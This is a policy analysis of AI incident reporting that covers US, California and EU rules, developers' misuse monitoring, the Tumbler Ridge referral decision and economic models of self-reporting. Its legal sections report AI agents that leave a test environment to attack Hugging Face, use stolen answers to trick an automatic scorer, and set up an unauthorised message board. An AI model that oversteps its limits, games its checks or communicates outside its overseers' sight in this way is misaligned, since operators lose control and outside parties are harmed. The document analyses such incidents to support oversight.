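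The White House has made demands that no statute requires companies to meet. In October its AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process, according to Hoefer. In September, six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits.

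The most detailed federal document is also voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out ten practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.

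The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that preserve human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies do not treat an agent's actions as uninstructed if they result from instructions planted by an attacker. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Hoefer reports that the practices include channels for telling the three agencies about both control incidents and near misses.

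These definitions cover much more than the state laws do. Anthropic's visa applications would count, as Hoefer notes, because the model left a practice form and submitted a real one. The unauthorised message board that OpenAI staff saw in May would very likely also count, since the agencies advise developers to keep agents to their intended channels of communication. But the developer sets its own criteria for recognising an incident, assigns its own severity scores, and can legally keep the result to itself.

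Australia did not appear in Wei and Heim's 2025 count of jurisdictions with mandates. Its government was planning tighter AI rules by November 2026, after the Medicare breach.

### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

The attack was clearly a control incident under the federal definition, because nobody had instructed the agents to leave their test environment, but the binding laws are harder to apply to it.

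Under California's law, only the deception category could apply, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena examine whether it did. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which may count as deceiving their developer. On another reading, they were using every available means to solve the task. METR's later finding that the agents were mainly trying to trick the automatic scorer strengthens the case for deception, although it is unclear whether a scorer counts as part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

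The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI, because it designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. SB 53 does list unsupervised cyberattacks and a model's evasion of its developer's control among the ways a catastrophe might happen, which supports reporting, but the developer would still have to connect this attack with harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The officials' conclusion that no report was due is therefore a reasonable reading of a narrow law.

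In the EU, lawyers disagree about how severe an incident must be to be reportable. Fischer and Presta doubt that the attack qualified, because it caused none of the outcomes in Article 3(49). They acknowledge that Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. Herbosch (2026) holds in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

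The code of practice supports Herbosch's conclusion, because its 5-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches would make little sense if such breaches never counted as serious incidents. The literal text supports Fischer and Presta, unless a court accepted that a break-in is serious harm to property. OpenAI has signed the code, so it would have a weaker argument for not reporting a breach than a developer that had not signed.

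Lawyers also dispute whether Article 55 applies to a model still in testing. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on it. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had never released. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese technology site, adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release.

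One reply to this argument is that the duty could apply through GPT-5.6 Sol, if Sol was on the EU market at the time. Sol was one of the two models involved, and Arnold and Llerena distinguish it from the unreleased model. Another reply is that the code of practice also extends incident reporting to models that never reach the market, but a voluntary code cannot add to the Act's legal requirements. A third is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". This exception fits the case poorly, because the Act defines such testing as a trial run outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside.

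Küsters has the stronger argument if we consider only the unreleased model. He considers the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He points out that aviation has independent accident investigators who cover test flights as well as ordinary ones. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office didn't settle that question, and it would also remain open if the next developer stayed silent.

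California and the EU leave different gaps. California's SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally, and a report must state whether the incident involved such use, but the law mostly requires reports only after people have been hurt. The EU sets no minimum number of victims for the harms it lists, but it is doubtful that its rules cover unreleased models.

### Where the duties depend on the company

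A reporting deadline does nothing until the company notices an event. Suppose that a reporting law had covered the breach of Australia's Medicare portal on 19 June, and that OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the latest possible date:

| Deadline after discovery | Latest date for the report | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
| 5 days | 17 August | 59 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |

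Even the shortest deadline would have left the government uninformed for eight weeks. The wiki case was worse in this respect because, as The Next Web points out, outside researchers found the activity before any monitoring system did.

Some provisions do address how companies detect problems. Article 72 will require providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how those systems perform, and Article 55 already requires developers to "keep track of" serious incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but lets them choose the method. But these duties can discourage companies from looking for problems if the law sets no minimum standard. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a duty to report whatever a risk assessment finds. If no rule states how thorough the assessment must be, a company can reduce its reports by assessing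 less.

After noticing an event, the company must classify it. Under Article 73 it judges whether its system was a likely cause, and under the state laws whether a model was deceptive. A company that decides an event does not qualify sends nothing, so the authority seldom learns of the decision. The RubyGems attack was an exception because outside researchers had published their findings. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew of the attack and was in contact with OpenAI, but that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the company had filed no formal report. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. OpenAI may have thought that the attack did not qualify, or may still have been establishing whether its agents were responsible.

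An authority that can demand documents depends less on these judgements. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks the same fines as one that breaks the main rules. National authorities have similar powers over high-risk systems. The Commission began sending requests for information in August 2026.

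The invented company from the first section, whose AI system causes 100 events a year, shows the limits of this power. When the company grows wary, it notices 60 events and reports 24. A complete search of its incident files could uncover the other 36. When it also looks less hard for events, it notices 40 and reports 16. The same search would then uncover only 24, because the 60 events the company didn't notice are not in its files.

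Raw logs might still contain traces of those 60, if the company has kept them. Automatic logs from high-risk systems will have to be kept for at least six months, and GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify what data frontier developers must preserve. Finding an event in such logs is also a large task. An authority that demanded the billions of agent runs in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach would need the staff and computing power to repeat the search, or would have to rely on OpenAI to do it.

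## What developers can see of misuse, and what they must be told

Developers search their records for people who misuse their models as well as for agents that go wrong. Misuse is any use that breaks the developer's rules, such as running a scam or planning an attack. A developer that hosts its own model can look for misuse directly, because every request passes through its servers, but it often depends on others to learn who a user is, what they did next and whether anyone was harmed.

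### From an automatic flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for dangerous use of ChatGPT. Automated systems scan users' messages and account activity. These systems include classifiers, which sort text into categories such as threats and harmless questions, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Trained staff then read flagged conversations with the surrounding messages and the account's earlier activity. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

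The automated checks work at several speeds, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Fast filters screen requests and replies as they pass through, and slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flagged. Periodic reviews of stored logs can pick up problems the fast filters missed. OpenAI points out that a message that seems harmless alone can look worrying next to others from the same person, which is why the logs matter.

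Human reviewers are necessary partly because real threats are rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them come from people who intend violence. A classifier that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations will produce about 100,000 false alarms. Staff would have to read more than 1,100 conversations for every real threat they found. These numbers are invented, but any search for rare events in a large body of text has the same problem. A stricter threshold for flagging reduces how much staff must read but misses more threats.

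Anthropic also studies conversations in bulk. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company's Clio system groups similar chat transcripts and then has Anthropic's model, Claude, label each group. Analysts can use Clio to find kinds of use that nobody had thought to look for. They learn what people do with the model, but generally not which conversations ended badly.

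The developers' published policies are less specific than this. Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of eleven developers and found that six explicitly described output monitoring, while the other five were vague. Anthropic's policy mentions keeping logs, analysing past use and paying people who find jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards). Google's rules for developers who use its Gemini models provide for automated and manual detection of violations. Its safety framework adds that Google may automatically monitor a model's written reasoning if the model becomes capable enough to undermine human control. A company may do more than its framework mentions.

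### How investigations begin and what they miss

Developers publish some of what they find. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, covers seven operations whose accounts the company banned. It credits an outside lead for only one, which OpenAI named "No Bell". After Meta shared a lead, OpenAI found an account, probably Russian, that was writing articles critical of the United States and its allies in Africa.

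The February report does not give the share of OpenAI's investigations that begin with a tip. One in seven would be a poor estimate, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and did not have to explain how each one started. The company has since described Chinese operations in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June) and Russian and Iranian ones in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October).

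Developers also share tips with each other under a voluntary agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information on threats, weaknesses in their models and dangerous capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that the first year brought concrete security improvements and that the group is still exploring sharing with governments. The forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or triggers a duty to report. Its members have an interest in narrow reporting rules, so the warning is partly a negotiating position.

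OpenAI often can't tell how much damage an operation did, even after catching it. One scam in the February report used a fake dating agency to defraud Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. In another case, accounts that probably originated in China drafted emails to American officials and policy analysts, but OpenAI could not establish whether anyone had sent them.

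OpenAI fills some of these gaps by searching the public internet. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had over 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to how many followers each account had, and it could not have predicted from the prompt which post would spread.

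AI may also play only a small part in an operation. The October report describes Russian operatives who used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Someone who saw only the operatives' ChatGPT accounts would have had a distorted picture of the centre's work.

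### Deployers, missing logs and open-weight models

A developer sees less when users reach its model through a deployer. In the hypothetical hospital, the developer would receive requests from the hospital's account and might not know which nurse had sent each one. A run of worrying requests from one person could then look like unconnected requests from many people. The hospital could identify who sent each request, but it would have to check, and it has far less experience detecting misuse than a large developer.

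Commercial confidentiality further limits what developers can see. Stein and colleagues observe that deployers and users often expect privacy from the company hosting the model, although the host may process their data anonymously for safety monitoring. Anonymous data can reveal a problem without identifying the deployer or user involved. Only two of the eleven frameworks that Sidhu and colleagues reviewed, those of Microsoft and NVIDIA, describe a way to trace outputs or problems once a model is part of someone else's product. NVIDIA's describes marking a model's output so that others can later identify its source.

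Some business contracts forbid the host to keep any logs. Automatic filters can still check a request as it passes through, but staff cannot go back to it later if they become suspicious. OpenAI found the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by re-examining old agent runs, which would have been impossible if it had deleted them. Customers have good reasons for such contracts, since a hospital's requests, for example, may contain patient details. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping less personal data can leave investigators without the detail they need to trace an incident.

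A developer receives none of the requests sent to an open-weight model running on someone else's machine. The February threat report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the politician who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

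Other status reports that the user pasted into ChatGPT described a much larger effort to harass critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI found matching activity online, but the content did not appear to come from its models. It learned of the work done with those models only because one participant used ChatGPT for editing.

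When offenders use several companies' models, each developer sees only part of the misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described using multiple models as increasingly common. The user behind "No Bell", for example, asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini. OpenAI could read that request, while Google would have seen anything the user then typed into Gemini. Neither company could see the whole sequence unless the other shared its part.

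### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to tell the police

The most closely examined decision about whether to refer a user to the police concerns the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. DW reports that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then shot dead five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

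OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered both a ban and a police referral. They banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

OpenAI has since loosened that threshold. Its staff can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June account under the new rules. OpenAI's evidence had not changed, so the missing report resulted from how the company classified what it had noticed. In terms of the accounting identity, OpenAI's detection (d) had worked but its reporting (r) had failed.

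OpenAI needed outside information to find the attacker's second account. Its system for catching banned users who return missed the account, and the company discovered it only after her name became public. OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by a law firm critical of OpenAI, draws on press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account. Some apparently wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it in June. The page also gives OpenAI's argument for restraint, that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived at their homes unannounced.

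An outsider can't easily judge the old threshold from this one case, because the judgment depends on how many users had conversations that looked equally alarming in June 2025. Referring ten such users would have been worthwhile for a chance to prevent the attack, but with ten thousand, the police would have had to visit a great many people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI could work out the number from its records. A referral might also have failed to prevent the shooting.

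*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, in which Owen and Hayes argue that Canada should bring consumer chatbots under a revised online harms law, reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations several times. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. In September 2026 British Columbia sued the company in California. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The refusal is compatible with O’Leary's promise to cooperate with the criminal investigation, because the police and the province are different recipients, but it left the province, which has a direct interest in the case, without the central piece of evidence.

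Police can also request user data directly from the developer. OpenAI counts these requests in its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024 and late 2025, and on its *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026. Non-content requests are for records other than the conversations. The figures in brackets are the number of requests that led OpenAI to disclose data, where it has reported this.

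| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months. User growth may explain some of the increase, and police have also learned that chat records can be useful evidence. But officers need to know whose records to ask for, so a request cannot replace a referral about someone they have never heard of.

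OpenAI reports child sexual abuse far more often than possible violence. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 such reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that reviews them and forwards them to the police. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that several reports may concern the same user or image, so the count overstates the number of offenders. US law obliges online services to report child abuse material that they know about. Staff can often recognise this material from the file alone, whereas to refer a possible attacker they have to predict what a person will do.

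### Reports from users and researchers

Users sometimes recognise a fault that a developer's own systems have missed. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and people began complaining online that it flattered them excessively. Some shared responses in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it. Dai and colleagues use the episode to argue that individual complaints are a form of evidence in their own right. OpenAI was already hosting the conversations, but the problem became obvious only after many users complained about the same behaviour.

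Social media worked well in that case because the fault affected many people and was easy to illustrate with a funny or alarming screenshot. It is less likely to expose an error that affects a few patients taking an unusual medicine. Dai and colleagues therefore propose a standing system in which people affected by an AI product report bad experiences, and an administrator combines the reports and acts on the patterns. For example, a hospital might collect clinicians' complaints about software that writes up appointments and discover that it tends to get medication schedules wrong. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

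Who runs the reporting system affects who learns of a problem. If the developer runs it, users' reports improve the developer's own records, and a regulator still has to wait for the developer to pass them on. A government agency or a charity could receive the same complaints directly, but it would have trouble checking them because the developer would usually hold the matching transcripts.

Existing channels mostly handle single faults. Sidhu and colleagues found that six of the eleven frameworks had reporting channels and eight had bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic has an email address for users' safety concerns, and Microsoft lets researchers report anonymously. Bounties encourage skilled people to find and report flaws, but they offer little to an ordinary user who received bad advice and doesn't know whether anyone else did. Dai and colleagues add that bounty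 programmes normally aim to fix each bug separately and seldom combine reports to look for patterns.

### Employees who conceal their use of AI

An employer can't report an incident involving a tool it doesn't know its staff are using. Suppose the nurse in the invented hospital had asked a chatbot her question through a personal account on her phone. Only she could connect the answer with the overdose, because the hospital would have no record of the exchange and the developer would see a question from a private individual, with no sign of a hospital or a patient.

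Such concealment appears to be common. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and over half of the employees who used AI at work admitted hiding their use. These answers are self-reported, and the people who conceal their use most carefully may have denied it in the survey too.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) suggests why employees might keep quiet about using AI. Across thirteen experiments, participants consistently placed less trust in people or organisations that disclosed using AI for a task than in those that did not disclose it. The tasks ranged from grading students' work to design, and those judged included professors, managers and investment funds. Trust was between 16% and 20% lower in examples involving a professor, a company's advertising and a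 graphic designer. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a sense that work done with AI is less legitimate.

People who disclosed their use of AI lost trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a rule requiring employees to declare it would not by itself remove their reason to hide it. Trust fell even further when a third party exposed the use. Employees who expect to be caught are therefore better off disclosing, while those who think exposure unlikely have reason to stay silent. The experiments measured participants' trust in those who disclosed, not how often real employees conceal their use as a result, and people might react quite differently to an admission in a workplace where everyone uses AI openly.

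### Whether monitoring changes what users reveal

People who know that staff may read their conversations and call the police could become more guarded or move to another service. Researchers can ask in surveys whether users would do this, but people are bad at predicting their own behaviour, particularly when the monitored service is useful and free.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared traffic to Wikipedia before and after June 2013, when news reports revealed the extent of the US National Security Agency's surveillance. Views of articles on terrorism-related topics fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the comparison. Most of these readers were looking up lawful information, so most of those who stayed away probably posed no threat. However, the study concerns an encyclopaedia and state surveillance, and a chatbot user who wants advice about a personal crisis may find it harder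 to stay away.

A 2025 court order made a similar test possible on ChatGPT. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it. In May, a US court hearing copyright claims by *The New York Times* and others ordered the company to preserve conversations it would otherwise have erased. The duty to preserve new conversations lasted until late September and exempted business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from keeping logs. A researcher could compare what people typed before and after the order became news, and check whether those with exempt accounts behaved differently, but would need OpenAI's logs to do so.

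The threat reports and the Tumbler Ridge letter contain too few observations of individuals' behaviour to generalise from. The Tumbler Ridge attacker used a second ChatGPT account after her first was banned. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement kept describing secret operations to ChatGPT after it had refused to help with one of them. Neither seems to have been deterred from confiding in ChatGPT, although people who were deterred would not appear in OpenAI's reports.

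This makes the developer's figures as ambiguous as a regulator's count of reports. If flagged threats fell after a well-publicised police referral, users could be making fewer plans or disclosing fewer of them, and OpenAI would have to learn which from the police, victims or another company.

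## Models of the decision to report

Whoever notices an AI incident has to decide whether to tell an authority. A developer that reports a break-in by its own agents risks fines and lawsuits. A nurse who reports her hospital's software gets someone else in trouble, and she risks her job or her colleagues' goodwill. Economists have modelled the first kind of decision, self-reporting, separately from the second, informing, and the models do not always agree about what happens when an authority becomes stricter.

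### When a company reports itself

Suppose a company knows about an incident and cares only about money. Let R be the expected cost of reporting it, including staff time, any fine for the incident itself, and the lawsuits and lost customers that follow. Let q be the chance that the authority finds out anyway, and S the total cost to the company if it does. Silence costs q·S on average, so the company reports when

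R < q·S

California's maximum fine is $1 million. Nobody has measured q, but if it is assumed to be 0.1, silence costs the company $100,000 on average at that maximum. The fine alone therefore makes reporting worthwhile only if reporting costs less than $100,000. Under the EU's much higher maximum, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, and the same q would make reporting worthwhile if it costs less than €30 million. Actual fines may fall well short of either maximum.

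The chance q is closely related to e, the chance that an outsider finds an unreported event. Companies have the least reason to report events that an authority is least likely to learn of otherwise. For a model that runs only inside its developer's company, q might be 0.01, and California's fine would then give the company a reason to report only if reporting costs it less than $10,000.

Fines are often a small part of the calculation. The table adds two other costs to the California example, with invented figures.

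| Costs included | R | S | q·S | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 to prepare a report; $1 million fine for concealment | $50,000 | $1 million | $100,000 | Reports |
| Also $5 million in lawsuits whenever the incident becomes known | $5.05 million | $6 million | $600,000 | Stays silent |
| Also $50 million in lost business if a cover-up comes to light | $5.05 million | $56 million | $5.6 million | Reports |

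Lawsuits appear in both R and S, but they still give the company a reason to stay silent, because reporting makes them certain and silence leaves only a one in ten chance of them. Damage to its reputation gives the company a reason to report if customers would forgive an incident but not a cover-up. If they would leave over the incident itself, the lost business belongs in R as well, and the company again does better by staying silent.

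A company and the authority also deal with each other repeatedly. If getting caught once would lead the authority to examine each of the company's next ten incidents more closely, at a cost to the company of $300,000 each, S rises by $3 million and q·S by $300,000. But if the authority answers a first report with a heavy fine, that company and others that notice will expect a higher R next time.

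In this model, a company loses trust in an authority when it expects a higher R or finds R harder to predict. Suppose a company facing the $100,000 threshold expects a report to cost $80,000, so it reports. Then the regulator unexpectedly punishes another company that reported. The first company now thinks there is a 90% chance that a report will cost only $40,000 and a 10% chance that it will cost $1 million. Its expected cost is now $136,000, so it stays silent, even though the most likely cost is lower than before.

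### Lower penalties for those who come forward

An authority can lower R by punishing reporters less, but companies might then take fewer precautions because they can confess and receive a lighter punishment. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that this need not happen. In its model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act that benefits them. The authority examines some of the population at random and penalises anyone it catches. Those who report themselves pay a smaller but certain penalty. People report if this smaller penalty is no more than the chance of examination multiplied by the full penalty. This is the rule above with fines as the only cost.

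Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies break a rule. The authority audits one company in ten, at $20,000 per audit, and fines each violator it catches $1 million. It spends $2 million and catches 10 violators on average. Suppose it then offers a reduced penalty of $100,000 to any company that reports itself. A company that breaks the rule still expects to pay $100,000, so the offer doesn't encourage violations. But all 100 violators report, and the authority can keep auditing one in ten of the other 900 companies with only 90 audits. It saves $200,000 and learns of 100 violations instead of 10.

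Cautious companies also benefit from reporting, because they exchange a small chance of a very large fine for a known payment. They lose this benefit if the regulator is unpredictable, because the outcome of reporting is then uncertain too.

The discount that leaves deterrence unchanged is S·(1 − q). In the example it is $900,000, or 90% of the fine, and it would be 50% if the authority caught half of all violators. Kaplow and Shavell infer that someone who confesses should receive a large reduction if the police have little evidence and a small one if the evidence is strong. A larger discount than S·(1 − q) weakens deterrence. With complete immunity, a company could break the rule, report itself and pay nothing. Guerrero and Innes's study of American states fits this distinction. It found that limited immunity for self-reporters tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased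 it.

Confessions save even more when an authority knows about an event but not who caused it, as RubyGems did for four months, because the authority can then stop investigating everyone else. For minor violations, however, handling the reports can cost more than the reports save. In the example, self-reporting saves an average of $2,000 in audits per violator, but the authority has to collect 100 payments instead of 10. If collecting a payment costs more than about $2,200, the scheme loses money. An authority that wants to learn about AI incidents might reasonably accept that loss in exchange for the information.

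Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people fail to report. The discount may be too small. People may underestimate the penalty or the chance of getting caught, or not realise that they have broken a rule. Some may know that the authority is unlikely to catch them in particular. The third reason is a serious problem for AI oversight, because a developer usually knows much better than the regulator how visible an incident was. If the regulator sets the reduced penalty at $100,000 because q averages 0.1, a company that estimates its own q at 0.02 will pay no more than $20,000 to report.

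### Whether to look for incidents at all

A company has to find an incident before it can report it. The American brewer Coors carried out a costly environmental review of its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state would never have known about the emissions if Coors had not looked for them. When Coors reported them, the state sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use the case to show why firms might avoid such reviews.

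In this model, a firm doesn't know what harm it is causing and must investigate before it can fix it. Investigating also makes the authority more likely to learn of any harm the firm leaves unfixed, because it creates documents that inspectors can find and informs employees who might talk. Suppose the harm costs $1 million, and the authority detects it 30% of the time if the firm has investigated and 15% if it has not. The authority sets the fine at $3.33 million so that a firm that knows about the harm bears its full cost on average.

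| Firm's choice | Expected cost if a repair costs $600,000 | Expected cost if a repair costs $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Investigates | $600,000 (repairs the harm) | $1 million (leaves it and risks the fine) |
| Does not investigate | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Not investigating costs the firm less in both columns, even before counting the cost of the investigation. In the first column this is a loss to society, because a $600,000 repair would have prevented $1 million of harm. The firm doesn't make the repair because the fine is right for a firm that has investigated but too low for one that hasn't.

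Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is to fine firms more if they have not investigated. In the example, fining those firms $6.67 million would make the expected cost of an unrepaired harm $1 million whether or not the firm had investigated. An authority can seldom observe how hard a firm investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose using three indirect signs of effort.

The fine can also depend on how the authority discovered the harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico suppose that a revealing document exposes 70% of the firms that are caught after investigating themselves, compared with 20% of the other firms that are caught. The authority can then charge less when it finds such a document, because the document suggests that the firm had investigated itself. Their text gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but their equations balance only at one and one-third times the harm, with a fine of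 eight times the harm when there is no document. This reverses the usual instinct to punish a company more severely when its files show that staff knew about a problem.

Disclosure is another sign that a firm has investigated, because a firm that has not investigated has nothing genuine to disclose. A discount for disclosure therefore rewards investigation too. But Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may report minor harms to divert attention from serious ones, and that firms that never investigated may invent moderate harms for the same purpose. The authority must also keep enough inspectors to make its threat against silent firms credible.

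Their last proposal is an extra fine for harms that a firm would have fixed if it had known about them. For instance, a developer would pay more if its agents had used a gap in its controls that a simple search of its logs would have revealed and that it would then have closed. To apply this rule, an authority needs a good idea of what repairs cost.

Penalties for concealment can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, if the penalties apply only to incidents a company knew about. Suppose a concealed incident has a 10% chance (q) of being exposed, and reporting it would cost the company $300,000 (R). If the penalty for concealment (S) is $1 million, the company stays silent about an incident it discovers, at an expected cost of $100,000. If S is $5 million, the expected cost of silence is $500,000, so the company reports the incident at a cost of $300,000. The higher penalty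 raises the reporting rate (r), but it also makes discovering an incident more expensive, which gives the company more reason not to look and lowers detection (d). If r rose from 0.4 to 0.8 while d fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the authority would still receive 24 reports for every 100 events.

Real developers have other reasons to search their records. Faults can drive customers away, and an outsider may find an incident first. For example, OpenAI's review of its old agent runs followed the Hugging Face attack. The theory applies best to routine searches that no customer or outside event has prompted.

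### Why silence does not prove guilt

A regulator could try to pressure silent companies into reporting by assuming the worst about them. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how this reasoning can force disclosure, a process called unravelling. For example, suppose five companies have had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents. Each knows its own number and can prove it for free, but the regulator knows only the range. If all five are silent, the regulator assumes each has had 2, the average.

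The companies with 0 and 1 incidents do better by disclosing. The three silent companies then average 3 incidents, so the company with 2 also discloses. The remaining two average 3.5, so the company with 3 discloses too. The regulator can then infer that the last company has had 4 incidents, even if it stays silent.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop partway if some companies have no information to disclose. Suppose five more companies have never looked for incidents but have also had an average of 2 each. The companies with 0, 1 and 2 incidents still disclose, but those with 3 and 4 can stay silent and be mistaken for the five that never looked. The seven silent companies have had about 2.4 incidents each on average, so the regulator can't treat silence as evidence of a bad record, and the company with 4 incidents appears much better than it is.

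OpenAI's silence towards RubyGems was ambiguous in this way, because outsiders could not tell whether the company had found the attack. AI developers also don't meet another condition for unravelling. A developer can prove that an incident happened by producing the record, but it can't easily prove that there were no others. Disclosure also hurts a company, so one with a fairly good record might stay silent because R is too high. An authority could restore some of the pressure to disclose by requiring a standard search and checking that each company had carried it out, because companies could then no longer excuse their silence by claiming ignorance.

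### When people inform on someone else

A person who reports someone else doesn't pay the resulting fine, so the decision to report depends more on what the authority will do with the information and whether the accused can retaliate. One influential model comes from research on counterinsurgency, in which a government fights rebels who live among civilians. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) assumes that the government has enough force to defeat any rebels it can find, but depends on civilians to tell it where they are. The paper tests the model's predictions against data on violence and reconstruction spending in Iraq.

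The model has four steps:

- Chance sets n, the strength of the community's norms in favour of rebel control. It can fall anywhere between a lowest value nL and a highest value nU with equal likelihood, and only the community knows it.
- The government chooses g, the services it will provide, and m, its military effort. At the same time, the rebels choose v, the level of violence they will attempt against the government.
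- The community sees these choices and decides how much information to share.
- The government or the rebels gain control of the territory.

If the government wins, the community receives the services but dislikes the government's control, so its net benefit is g − n. If the rebels win, it suffers from their violence, which is worth −v. The community prefers government control when g − n is greater than −v, so it informs when

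g + v > n

The community therefore shares everything it knows if government services and rebel violence together outweigh the norms favouring the rebels, and otherwise shares nothing.

The government and the rebels do not know n, so they can only estimate the chance that the community will inform. That chance is (g + v − nL)·f, where f = 1/(nU − nL) spreads the probability evenly over the range of norms. Information is useful only if the government can act on it. Let h(m) be the chance that it gains control once the community has informed. This is zero without any military effort and approaches 1 as effort increases. The overall chance of government control is then

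(g + v − nL)·f·h(m)

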